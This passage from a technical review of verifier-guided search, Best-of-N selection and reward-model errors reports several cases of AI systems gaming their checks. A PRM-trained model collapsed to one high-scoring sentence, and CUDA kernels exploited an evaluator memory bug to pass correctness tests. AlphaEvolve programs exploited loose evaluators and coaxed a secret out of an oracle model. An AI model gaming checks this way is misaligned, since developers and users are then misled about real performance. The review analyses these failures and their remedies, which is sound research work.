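In these experiments, it is hard to separate the verifier's errors from the way the search uses its scores. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, construct two examples in which the errors are known exactly. They study a system that samples each token in proportion to the generator's probability and the value of the resulting text:

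$$P(a) \propto \pi_0(a \mid \text{text so far}) \times V(\text{text so far} + a)$$

The value *V* is the average reward of the texts the generator would go on to write. If every value is exact, this rule produces each finished text with the right probability, which is proportional to the generator's own probability times the reward.

In the first example, the generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely, and a string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no *c*. Rewarded strings should therefore contain *a* and *b* in equal proportions. Suppose the verifier is exact except that it overvalues every partial string ending in *a* by 10%. The system then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

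That bias is hard to see in a short string, but it affects every letter. The total variation distance between the system's strings and the correct distribution runs from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they do not overlap:

| Length of string | Approximate distance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

No value is wrong by more than 10%, but the longest strings are almost entirely different from those the system should write. They all still avoid *c*, so the distortion grows without producing more wrong answers. If the letters stood for steps that affect correctness, the same process would reduce accuracy.

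The second example uses strings of 0s and 1s, with a higher reward for more 1s. In the correct distribution, 73% of the digits are 1s. The verifier's values are exact but arrive one step late, so the score for a new digit depends only on the digits before it. A 0 and a 1 therefore get the same score, so the verifier gives no guidance and the system writes half 0s and half 1s, as the generator would alone.

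Errors grow like this only when the verifier's values are inconsistent with one another, meaning that the value of a partial text differs from the average value of its possible continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the values are exactly consistent, their errors do not build up with length, even if the values are for the wrong reward. A verifier that learns each value separately from sampled continuations is not guaranteed to be consistent.

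### Going back at random

The late score in the second example can't help the system to choose the next digit, but it does contain information about the previous one. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, uses that information by letting the system delete what it has just written. At each turn it does one of the following:

1. With probability one half, it stays where it is. This is a technical condition that the proof needs.
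2. Otherwise, it adds a token or deletes the last one. Each possible addition has a weight equal to the generator's probability for the token times the value of the longer text. Deletion has a weight equal to the value of the current text.

In the middle of a string in the second example, when the system has just written a 0, its next move deletes it 65% of the time, compared with only 41% for a 1. The system therefore keeps more 1s, even though it was no more likely to write a 1 than a 0.

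MCTS and best-first search can also backtrack, but they do so to find a high score. VGB backtracks at random, with probabilities chosen so that errors in the intermediate values cancel out in the finished texts.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove this under two conditions. Every intermediate value must be within a fixed factor of the truth, and the system must know the true reward of a finished text. If a text has *H* tokens and the values are wrong by at most a factor of 1 + ε, the number of turns that a run needs grows roughly as

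$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

The finished texts then come as close as desired to the correct distribution, however long they are. A run may end on an unfinished text, so the system may need to repeat it, and the total work grows roughly as $H^3$, compared with only *H* steps for sampling forwards. VGB can still take far less work than sampling from the generator until it produces a good text by chance, which can take exponentially many attempts.

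The second condition is strong, because in many tasks the true reward is what the verifier has to estimate. The researchers also prove a weaker guarantee that drops this condition and requires the values to be accurate only on average. Most texts that are likely under the correct distribution keep a reasonable probability under VGB, so applying Best-of-N to several VGB samples can still find a good one.

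The experiments used small tasks. On the *a*, *b*, *c* task with a trained verifier, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than forward sampling did, and its advantage grew with length. On a task that requires balanced brackets, no setting of Best-of-N or another common block-by-block method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

In a third task, Qwen-2.5-0.5B had to write valid test cases for a Python function. VGB's test cases had a more accurate spread of lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for forward sampling. The two methods matched the mix of data types about equally well. The researchers stopped each run at the first finished text, which the theory does not cover. They also acknowledge that most of the benefits required extra computation. None of these tasks shows that VGB would solve more of the maths problems that beam search handled poorly.

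### Verifiers that never discard a valid solution

An exact checker avoids the risk differently, because it can discard a path only after proving that the path is hopeless. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a search around such checks. Its verifier can pass a step, fail it or return "unknown", and the search may continue after an "unknown". To fail a step, the verifier must name a conflict core, which is a set of decisions that no valid solution contains together.

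Suppose the task is to make 24 from the cards 1, 3, 4 and 6, using each once. The generator begins with 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 6. It then adds 4 and 6 to get 10, and adds the remaining 4 to get 14. An ordinary search would go back and try another second step. An exact checker can instead try every way of combining 4, 4 and 6 and show that none gives 24, so the first step alone is the conflict core. CORE returns directly to that step and never tries it again. Starting with 3 ÷ 4 instead leads to a solution, because 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 and 6 ÷ 1/4 = 24.

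The proof that this pruning is safe takes only a few lines. CORE discards a branch only if it contains a conflict core, and by definition no valid solution contains one. Song and colleagues also prove that CORE finds a solution whenever one exists, provided that:

- every conflict core is correct,
- the number of options and the number of steps are finite,
- the generator eventually proposes every legal option,
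- the verifier never rejects the beginning of a valid solution,
- the final check is exact, and
- the search does not run out of budget.

Real searches with language models will usually violate the third and last of these. In the experiments, the generator proposed four options per decision and the search stopped after 32 verifier calls. So a run could miss a solution because the generator never proposed the right step, even if no conflict core had ruled it out.

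On 2,000 graph-colouring puzzles, CORE and an ordinary backtracking search solved every one. For puzzles with 30 variables, CORE needed a median of 134.5 verifier calls, compared with 223.5. Across five tasks in mathematics, planning and programming, it was more accurate than Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method, and used fewer calls:

| Generator | Tree of Thoughts | CORE | Verifier calls per problem |
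|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.5% | 75.9% | 18.6 against 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 19.0 against 12.0 |

A majority vote over eight solutions reached 64.4% and 75.6%. Song and colleagues did not test Best-of-N with the same checks, so their results don't show how much of the lead over voting came from checking individual steps.

The gain over Tree of Thoughts was largest where exact rules cover the whole task. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 6.0 points on a block-stacking task, where a program can check every move, and 1.8 points on the math word problems in GSM8K. In a word problem, the program can check the arithmetic but returns "unknown" for most of the reasoning in words. It won't reject a valid solution, but it may fail to catch a misreading of the question. Wei and colleagues likewise recommend tree search mainly for tasks with reliable checks on the final result,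 and they describe step scores in retrieval-based question answering as fragile when noisy.

A language model could name the decisions it suspects caused a failure, which would extend CORE to tasks without exact rules. Song and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using its suspicions to guide the search without permanently ruling anything out. Accuracy was 74.9%, one point lower than with proven conflicts, and the search needed 14.3 verifier calls per problem instead of 10.9. Treating such suspicions as proof would bring back the original danger in a worse form, because one mistaken conflict would remove every solution containing those decisions from the whole search.

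## What happens when the generator adapts to the verifier?

The searches described so far did not change the generator's weights, so a larger search encountered more of the verifier's errors only because it drew more samples. But developers often train the generator on the verifier's scores, and some systems put high-scoring candidates into the next prompt. In both cases, the generator writes more outputs like those that scored well, including those the verifier overrated.

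### When every candidate scores alike

Suppose that, before training, 64 candidates have scores spaced evenly from 0.20 to 0.95. Neighbouring scores are about 0.012 apart, so overrating a candidate by 0.02 moves it up only one place. After training, the 64 scores lie between 0.97 and 0.99. The search selects the candidate with 0.99, but if the verifier has overrated it by 0.02, its score should have been 0.97, which would have put it last.

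The verifier's errors can be the same size as before, but the candidates now differ less in quality. The earlier formula shows how much this reduces the gain from selection. For 64 candidates, the average gain is the factor in that formula multiplied by 2.34, the average of the largest of 64 standard normal draws. Here $\sigma_G$ is the spread of the candidates' true reward and $\sigma_V$ is the spread of the verifier's errors.

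| Generator | $\sigma_G$ | $\sigma_V$ | Average gain from Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.23 |
| After training | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |

With the second row's values, 64 scores would typically span about 0.02, as in the example, and about 94% of their variation would be error.

The earlier tests of a score's influence would not detect this change. Lowering the winner's score still makes the system return a different text. The KL formula still gives 3.17 nats for 64 candidates, because it depends only on the candidates' ranks.

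High, uniform scores can be accurate. If 98% of the candidates are correct, the verifier has little left to decide. But if the generator has learned to produce text that the verifier overrates, nearly all of them may be wrong. The scores look the same either way, so a developer has to check whether the candidates are correct.

### Training on a PRM's scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained a generator in this way and tracked its accuracy alongside the score. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They used GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

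The paper's summary combines results from two runs that failed in different ways when it reports PRM scores above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. The solutions were elaborate but flawed. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

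In the Qwen run, the generator ended up writing only a sentence about solving the problem step by step. A solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step, so adding steps could lower the score but never raise it, and a harmless opening line was the safest output. Best-of-N would have nothing to choose between, because every candidate would be the same sentence with the same score. Tiwari and colleagues had also tried to fool the PRMs deliberately, but in these runs ordinary training was enough to fool them.

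The 4% is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy before training, which the paper describes only as "near zero". The exam has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Results for related models give a rough idea of the starting accuracy. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports that an older maths model with 1.5 billion parameters solved one problem and its successor solved three. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives 12.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger version of the model that Tiwari and colleagues trained. Their small, unspecialised model probably started with one correct answer or none. The Skywork run therefore shows the score rising about eightfold without a clear gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show that training ruined a capable model.

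It also doesn't show that the PRM held the model back. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight solutions per group, 92% of groups contain no correct solution, so even a perfect verifier would rarely have one to reward. The paper doesn't report a comparison run that rewarded correct final answers, which would have helped settle this.

To estimate how much of the higher score came from style, the researchers took the Skywork-trained model's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems, which were not in its training data. They used GPT-4o to reword the solutions without changing the mathematics, then scored them again:

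| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the trained model's solutions removed 0.169 of that. If rewording changes only style, then style accounts for 43% of the gain. In the earlier tests, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores from Skywork's larger PRM by only 0.02, so the drop here is much larger. But the researchers did not reword the solutions from before training that they used for comparison. If rewording had lowered those scores by 0.02 as well, style would account for 38% of the gain.

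Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 57% the content component, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems barely changed. Some of it may be content that the PRM overrates, such as unnecessary steps.

Training can continue after the scores have bunched together. Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A group with scores from 0.97 to 0.99 can therefore change the weights about as much as one with scores from 0.20 to 0.95, even if the ranking within the narrower group is mostly noise.

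### Moving the choice into the weights

Distillation builds the verifier's choices into the generator more directly. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that a single answer follows the same distribution as the output of Best-of-N. The user gets the benefit of the selection without the model having to generate N answers each time.

The training combines two objectives. The first trains the model to imitate the winners of Best-of-N runs on the original generator. The second rewards the model's own answers based on the share of the original generator's answers that score no higher. The researchers estimate this share by scoring a few fresh samples, 16 per prompt in their summarisation experiments. Imitation alone can spread the model's probability over too many answers, and the second objective alone can concentrate it on too few.

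Sessa and colleagues also show that Best-of-N is the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose that training maximises a reward *r* minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator $\pi_0$. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability of

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If no two answers tie, Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile *p* by $N p^{N-1}$. Since $p^{N-1}$ equals $e^{(N-1)\log p}$, this is the same formula with log *p* as the reward and 1/(*N* − 1) as β. A larger *N* therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty for departing from the original generator.

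The researchers conjecture that this reward is harder to hack than the raw score. The reward rises by 0.59 between the median and the 90th percentile but by only 0.10 between the 90th and the 99th, so the model gains more from avoiding poor answers than from reaching the top. However high an answer's score is, it gets no more than the reward for first place. But the verifier still determines the percentiles, so an answer that it wrongly ranks first gets the highest reward.

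In tests on Google's Gemma models, BOND achieved higher rewards for a given divergence than standard reinforcement learning methods. It also improved results on academic benchmarks, which are better evidence of real improvement because the reward model doesn't score them.

Developers can also repeat the process. Applying Best-of-N to a model that already imitates Best-of-N is equivalent to applying Best-of-$N^2$ to the original model, so ten rounds with two candidates each are equivalent to Best-of-1,024. Later work such as *Faster WIND*, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites alongside BOND, aims to speed up these rounds.

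Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an *N* causes overoptimisation, and splitting the search into small rounds does not prevent it. In the earlier illustration of Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold score peaked at about 150 candidates. Repeated rounds of Best-of-2 would pass that point in the eighth round.

The four-candidate example shows what happens to the decision. Suppose that the generator writes only solutions A to D, each a quarter of the time, and that developers distil Best-of-4 into it perfectly, once and then again:

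| Answer | Original generator | Distilled once | Distilled twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 25% | 68% | 99% |
| B (correct) | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| C (correct) | 25% | 6% | Under 1% |
| D (wrong) | 25% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The distilled model writes A without computing a score, so an observer can no longer make it switch to B by lowering A's score. Running the verifier on the answer afterwards would still give 0.91, but that score no longer affects which answer the model writes.

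Correcting the verifier at this stage would not reverse the decision. Suppose a developer fixes it so that B scores highest, and goes back to choosing the best of four samples. The system would return B 68% of the time with the original generator, but only 4% of the time with the generator distilled twice, because the other 96% of pools would not contain B. The verifier's old mistake is now in the generator's weights, and undoing it would take more training or a return to the earlier model.

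### Feedback without training

A generator with fixed weights can still adapt if the search changes its prompts. In evolutionary program search, a language model writes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the system puts some of the highest-scoring ones into later prompts as examples. The scores affect both what the generator writes next and which program the system returns.

This feedback can spread an exploit quickly. Suppose one new program in 1,000 exploits a bug in the evaluator, but half do once the prompt includes a program that exploits it. Among 1,000 independent samples, about one would exploit the bug. If an evolutionary search produced its first exploit after 500 programs and kept it in the prompts, about 250 of the next 500 programs would exploit the bug.

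In February 2025, Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of language models proposes four kernels at a time. The system measures each kernel's speed and checks its output against that of ordinary code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It then puts up to five correct kernels into the next prompt, ordered from slowest to fastest.

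The report claimed that the system had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, and some operations ran at least 50 times faster. Outside analysts could not confirm Sakana's claims. By 24 February, the company had admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to a news report, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases.

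Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that does nothing can pass because the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier correct result. The kernel is also extremely fast, so a search for speed will rank it highly and show it to the generator as a good example.

Sakana's researchers returned to the problem in September with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their revised system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some of the cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than the originals. Three false hundredfold speedups among 200 tasks would be enough to raise the average by about 1.5.

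Cheating may not explain all of the drop from 3.13 to 1.49. Some KernelBench tasks have inefficient reference code, which a correct kernel can beat easily. Others contain redundant operations, and a kernel that skips them may produce the right output for the test without being useful elsewhere.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, to 67 mathematical problems. In most cases, the evolved programs search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points, and the evaluator scores the best object each program finds within a time limit.

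The researchers report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up, such as checking a condition only at selected points. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, cos(20π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at every test point, although it falls to −1 halfway between them.

Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, gives another example in *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners, but their first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. He says AlphaEvolve was very good at finding such exploits, including degenerate shapes and near misses.

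Partial credit can also be useful. On a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders guided the search better than a count of how many touched. The count is closer to the goal, but it gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer together unless they touch.

In an experiment with a guessing game, programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to question an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. The search exploited the oracle by finding ways of asking that made it give the function away, for example by replying that it was easy to decide "whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The best programs then competed on how quickly they could get the oracle to reveal the function.

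The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions so that it could not succeed by luck or by specialising in one type. This made the score more reliable in that respect, but it took so much computation that they chose a weaker oracle that needed less. Restricting the oracle's answers to "yes" or "no" stopped the leak, but the answers were still often wrong.

Adaptation can also help when the evaluator is sound. On a 64 × 64 grid, AlphaEvolve placed 112 points without any three forming an isosceles triangle, beating the previous record of 110. A program can check this condition exactly, so the score matches the goal and leaves no gap to exploit. But an exact check covers only the cases it tests. On a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was told to find a method that works on every size of square grid, but the evaluator tested only sizes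 that are perfect squares. Its program was optimal for those sizes and inconsistent for others.

These accounts show that exploits happen but not how often. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies that question using thousands of runs and a set of tasks hidden from the agents. Exploits can greatly affect the measured ability of current models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

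It isn't always clear whether a higher score is an exploit. In another AlphaEvolve experiment, programs questioned three guards to find which of three doors hid $110. Cheap language models played the guards, each with its own rule for when to tell the truth. The search soon found questions that would guarantee the prize if the guards followed their rules, but the program earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the convoluted wording. Later programs asked the same thing more clearly and earned up to $94. This was a real improvement if the score was supposed to measure how well a program could get answers from those particular models. But if it was supposed to measure the strategy's logic, which was already perfect, $83 was too low and the later rise was irrelevant.

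## Can the score be kept accurate, and how can that be checked?

The scores alone rarely show whether a search needs to stop earlier, choose by a different rule or use a better verifier, so someone usually has to check the actual quality of a sample of the answers.

### Finding the stopping point

HedgeTune, the algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses how many candidates to generate. It needs a set of answers that have both a verifier score and a true reward. It converts each score to a percentile *u* and finds the *N* at which a larger search stops helping. For Best-of-N, this is the solution of

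$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

where *r*(*u*) is the true reward at percentile *u*. The left-hand side is the slope of the average true reward as *N* increases.

Suppose that answers between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the score are correct and all others are wrong. If the system returns the highest-scoring of *N* answers, the chance that it is correct is $0.95^N - 0.5^N$, which peaks at about *N* = 4. That chance is 45% with one answer, 75% with four, and 4% with 64.

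HedgeTune adds no computation once it has set *N*, and it doesn't need the generator's probabilities. Its main requirement is true-reward data. With 1,000 labelled answers to a prompt, only about seven have scores in the top 1/150, where the winner of a 150-candidate search usually lies. If the true reward peaks at around *N* = 150, the estimate of the peak's position depends on very few answers. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, but a larger reward model supplied the "true" rewards. They suggest that developers could also use a language-model judge. HedgeTune would then set *N* where the judge's scores peak, which is the right place only if the judge is accurate.

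The calibration is also specific to one generator. If developers retrain the generator on the verifier's scores, the relationship between percentile and true reward can change, so they need new labels to recalibrate.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A method called *caution* keeps the large search but lowers the scores of unusual candidates, since a reward model is more likely to misjudge text unlike its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe the procedure:

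1. The generator writes ordinary answers to a set of training prompts. Nobody has to label them.
2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations at one layer for these answers.
3. During a search, the system measures the predictor's squared error on each candidate. The error tends to be larger for text unlike the training answers.
4. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the candidate with the highest result.

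The researchers tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the reward model. They trained the predictor only on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, so the harder problems of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard were outside its training data. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any *N* up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
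|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5% on GSM8K. The 15.5% figure compares caution's best result with the reward model's result at 512 candidates. When both used 512 candidates, caution's result was 9.6 percentage points higher.

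On the two harder benchmarks, adding the reward model's score to the penalty made the choice worse. All three rules return the same answer when *N* is 1, so a single answer on BigBench-Hard was right at most about 17% of the time. The penalty alone, which chooses the most typical candidate, therefore improved on a single answer by about five points or more. Majority voting works for a similar reason. Choosing the typical answer can fail on a problem the generator usually gets wrong, because the correct answer may be the unusual one.

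In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy solution about laundry first out of 1,000, although the solution was wrong and left out the required answer format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting missing formatting, which a simple program could also do.

The penalty works less well if the predictor is too accurate. Larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones on the reward model's activations, but final accuracy was lower with them (78–80% against 81–82%) because they also reproduced the activations for unusual text. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network greatly reduced the benefit. The penalty takes roughly as much compute as the score itself, and its weight needs tuning, although weights from 0.6 to 0.8 all worked well on GSM8K.

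### Is Best-of-N the wrong rule?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much any selection rule must lose when the verifier is imperfect. They compare the selected answer with one from an ideal policy $\pi^{*}$ that writes good answers, and measure how well the generator $\pi_0$ covers those answers by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{*}}\left[\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

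This measure of coverage differs from the earlier one, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, and a lower value is better. If the ideal policy always writes one particular answer and the generator writes it 2% of the time, *C* is 50.

Let ε² be the verifier's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection rule has cases where it loses at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ of true reward compared with the ideal policy. C is larger when the generator rarely writes good answers, so verifier errors reduce true reward more in those cases.

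Best-of-N can fall short of even this limit. It can make an answer up to *N* times as likely, so if the verifier's errors are concentrated on rare answers, the mean squared error on the selected answer can rise to *N*ε². A small search avoids this but may contain no good answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the loss is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

Even with the best *N*, the loss under Best-of-N can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the verifier's typical error, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the best possible rule. Making that error ten times smaller would reduce the guaranteed loss by a factor of ten under the best rule but only 4.6 under Best-of-N.

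Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies the generator's probability for each answer by

$$\max\left(0, \frac{s - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where *s* is the score and β controls how cautious the rule is. The system sets λ so that the multiplier averages 1 over the pool, then accepts candidates at random with a probability proportional to their multipliers. For the four candidates A to D, with β = 0.1, the multipliers are 2.15, 1.85, 0 and 0, so sampling from the pool would return A 54% of the time and B 46%. For a fixed β, the multiplier has a ceiling that does not rise with *N*, so a larger search doesn't weaken the guarantee.

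Huang and colleagues tested the rule on 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and 8,192 candidates. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% and their rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their rule raised it by 12.4%. Their rule had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. They also tuned β while keeping *N* fixed, which gave their rule an advantage.

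They suspect that the differences are small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong. If the generator is right 20% of the time and the ideal policy keeps only its correct answers, each correct answer is five times as likely under the ideal policy as under the generator. When no answer's ratio between these two probabilities is much larger than the average, Best-of-N with a well-chosen *N* comes close to the best possible rule.

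### The case for Best-of-N

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by changing the assumptions. It does not claim to refute the first paper, which Adam Block also co-wrote.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High average true reward | A high chance of beating a fresh answer from the generator |
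| Verifier's error | Mean squared difference between the score and the true reward | Average disagreement about which of two answers is better, with half a point if only one of them sees a tie |
| Generator's coverage | The average ratio *C* | The probability in the ideal policy that exceeds *M* times the generator's |
| Best-of-N with the best *N* | Can fall short of the best rule | Matches the best rule up to a logarithmic factor |
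| Best-of-N with a very large *N* | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Both papers measure the verifier's error on the generator's ordinary answers and assume independent samples for a fixed prompt. Sriraman and Block's measure of coverage is

$$E_M = \sum_y \max\big(0,\ \pi^{*}(y) - M\pi_0(y)\big)$$

If the ideal policy always writes an answer that the generator writes 1% of the time, $E_{50}$ is 0.5 and $E_{100}$ is zero. With a pairwise error of $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, no rule can guarantee a loss much below the minimum of $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_M$ over *M*. Best-of-N with a suitable *N* comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum.

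One objection to squared error is that doubling every score would change the error without changing any of Best-of-N's choices. Reward models trained on preferences also learn from comparisons, so it is unclear whether the size of the true reward means anything beyond the order of the answers.

Missing a rare, excellent answer matters much more if the aim is to maximize reward than if it is to beat fresh samples. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true reward of 100, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. A system that returns the best ordinary answer gets 99 points less reward than one that finds the rare answer. But it already beats 99.9% of fresh samples, and finding the rare answer would raise that only to 99.95%, counting a tie as half a win. Huang and colleagues' worst cases for Best-of-N depend on rare answers of this kind.

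Win rate is a sensible aim for a writing assistant, where an answer only has to be better than the alternatives, but a poor one for an agent that could delete a user's files. If a rule chose a disastrous action once in 100 tasks, the win rate would fall by at most one percentage point, however serious the damage.

Sriraman and Block also offer a simple rule that doesn't get steadily worse as the search grows. The system generates *N* candidates and picks one at random from the top 1/*M* by score, with *M* fixed in advance. In the earlier example of a verifier with a rare fault, the best of 10,000 candidates had an average true reward of zero. With *M* = 64, the system would choose among the top 157 candidates, about ten of them faulty, and the average would be about 2.4. Finding a good *M* again takes some knowledge of the true reward. For the same *M*, the rule's guarantee covers win rate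 but not average reward.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the average or the lowest score. This helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models score one answer 0.95, 0.92 and 0.20, and another 0.85, 0.84 and 0.86. The first answer has the highest single score, but the second has a higher average and minimum.

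The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If *K* reward models each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.625σ². Adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.5σ², which is the variance that two models with independent errors would give.

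*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared two kinds of reward-model ensemble. In one, the models share the same pretraining and differ only in the random seed used for preference training. In the other, each model also has its own pretraining seed. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, the separately pretrained ensembles had significantly higher win rates. On a helpfulness task with 32 candidates, the differences were not significant. Separate pretraining also takes much more compute than repeating the last stage of training.

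Neither kind of ensemble eliminates reward hacking. For example, every member may learn to overrate length, and lowering scores when members disagree won't catch this because they all agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement reveals errors specific to one member but not errors that all members share. The paper adds that a guarantee against hacking has to cover the candidate the system selects. Low disagreement on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence about the answer a large search selects.

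### What an exact checker certifies

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids the errors of a learned score because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid under its rules. But it checks the theorem as written in its formal language, which may not be the theorem the user meant.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open problems written in Lean, classifies translation errors. Some come from misplaced brackets or quantifiers, a missing assumption, or a mistake in the original source. Subtler errors come from Lean's definitions. Its natural numbers include zero, and subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that *n* − 1 never equals *n* looks true but is false in Lean, because 0 − 1 equals 0.

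These errors also occur when language models do the translation. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system of agents whose proofs were valid, so Lean accepted them, even though the statements they proved were weaker than intended. Some statements assumed structure that the theorem was supposed to derive, and some definitions excluded cases that the theorem was supposed to cover.

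Searching can make this problem worse if the generator writes both the statement and the proof. Suppose that 10% of its translations of a hard theorem are too weak, and that it proves half of the weak ones but only 1% of the faithful ones. Then only about 15% of the proofs that pass would prove the intended theorem. Generating more candidates would raise the chance that one passes, but it wouldn't change the 15%.

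The remedy is to have an expert check the formal statement before the search and then keep it fixed, so that the generator can change only the proof. But checking an informal proof step by step requires translating many statements. *FaithSieve* (2026) counts a result from Lean as strong evidence only if the formal statement covers the same step of the argument and faithfully expresses its claim. A person or a program still has to judge whether the translation is faithful, and if a language model does this, the verifier is again partly learned.

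Formal proofs also take work. In one chapter of the tensor network project, about 240 lines of ordinary mathematics became about 650 lines of Lean.

### Checking a deployed search

Whatever remedy a developer chooses, they still need to check the search on the tasks it handles in use. They should first save the rejected candidates, their scores, and the versions of the generator and verifier. For beam search, they should also save the partial solutions the search drops. The generator can later finish a sample of these to show whether any would have led to a better answer.

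Next, the developer takes a random sample of tasks and finds the true reward of every saved candidate, for example through expert review. A labelled pool of *M* candidates is enough to calculate the result of Best-of-N for any *N* up to *M*. If the candidates are in order from the lowest score to the highest, with no ties, the chance that candidate *i* would win among *N* drawn at random is

$$\binom{i-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

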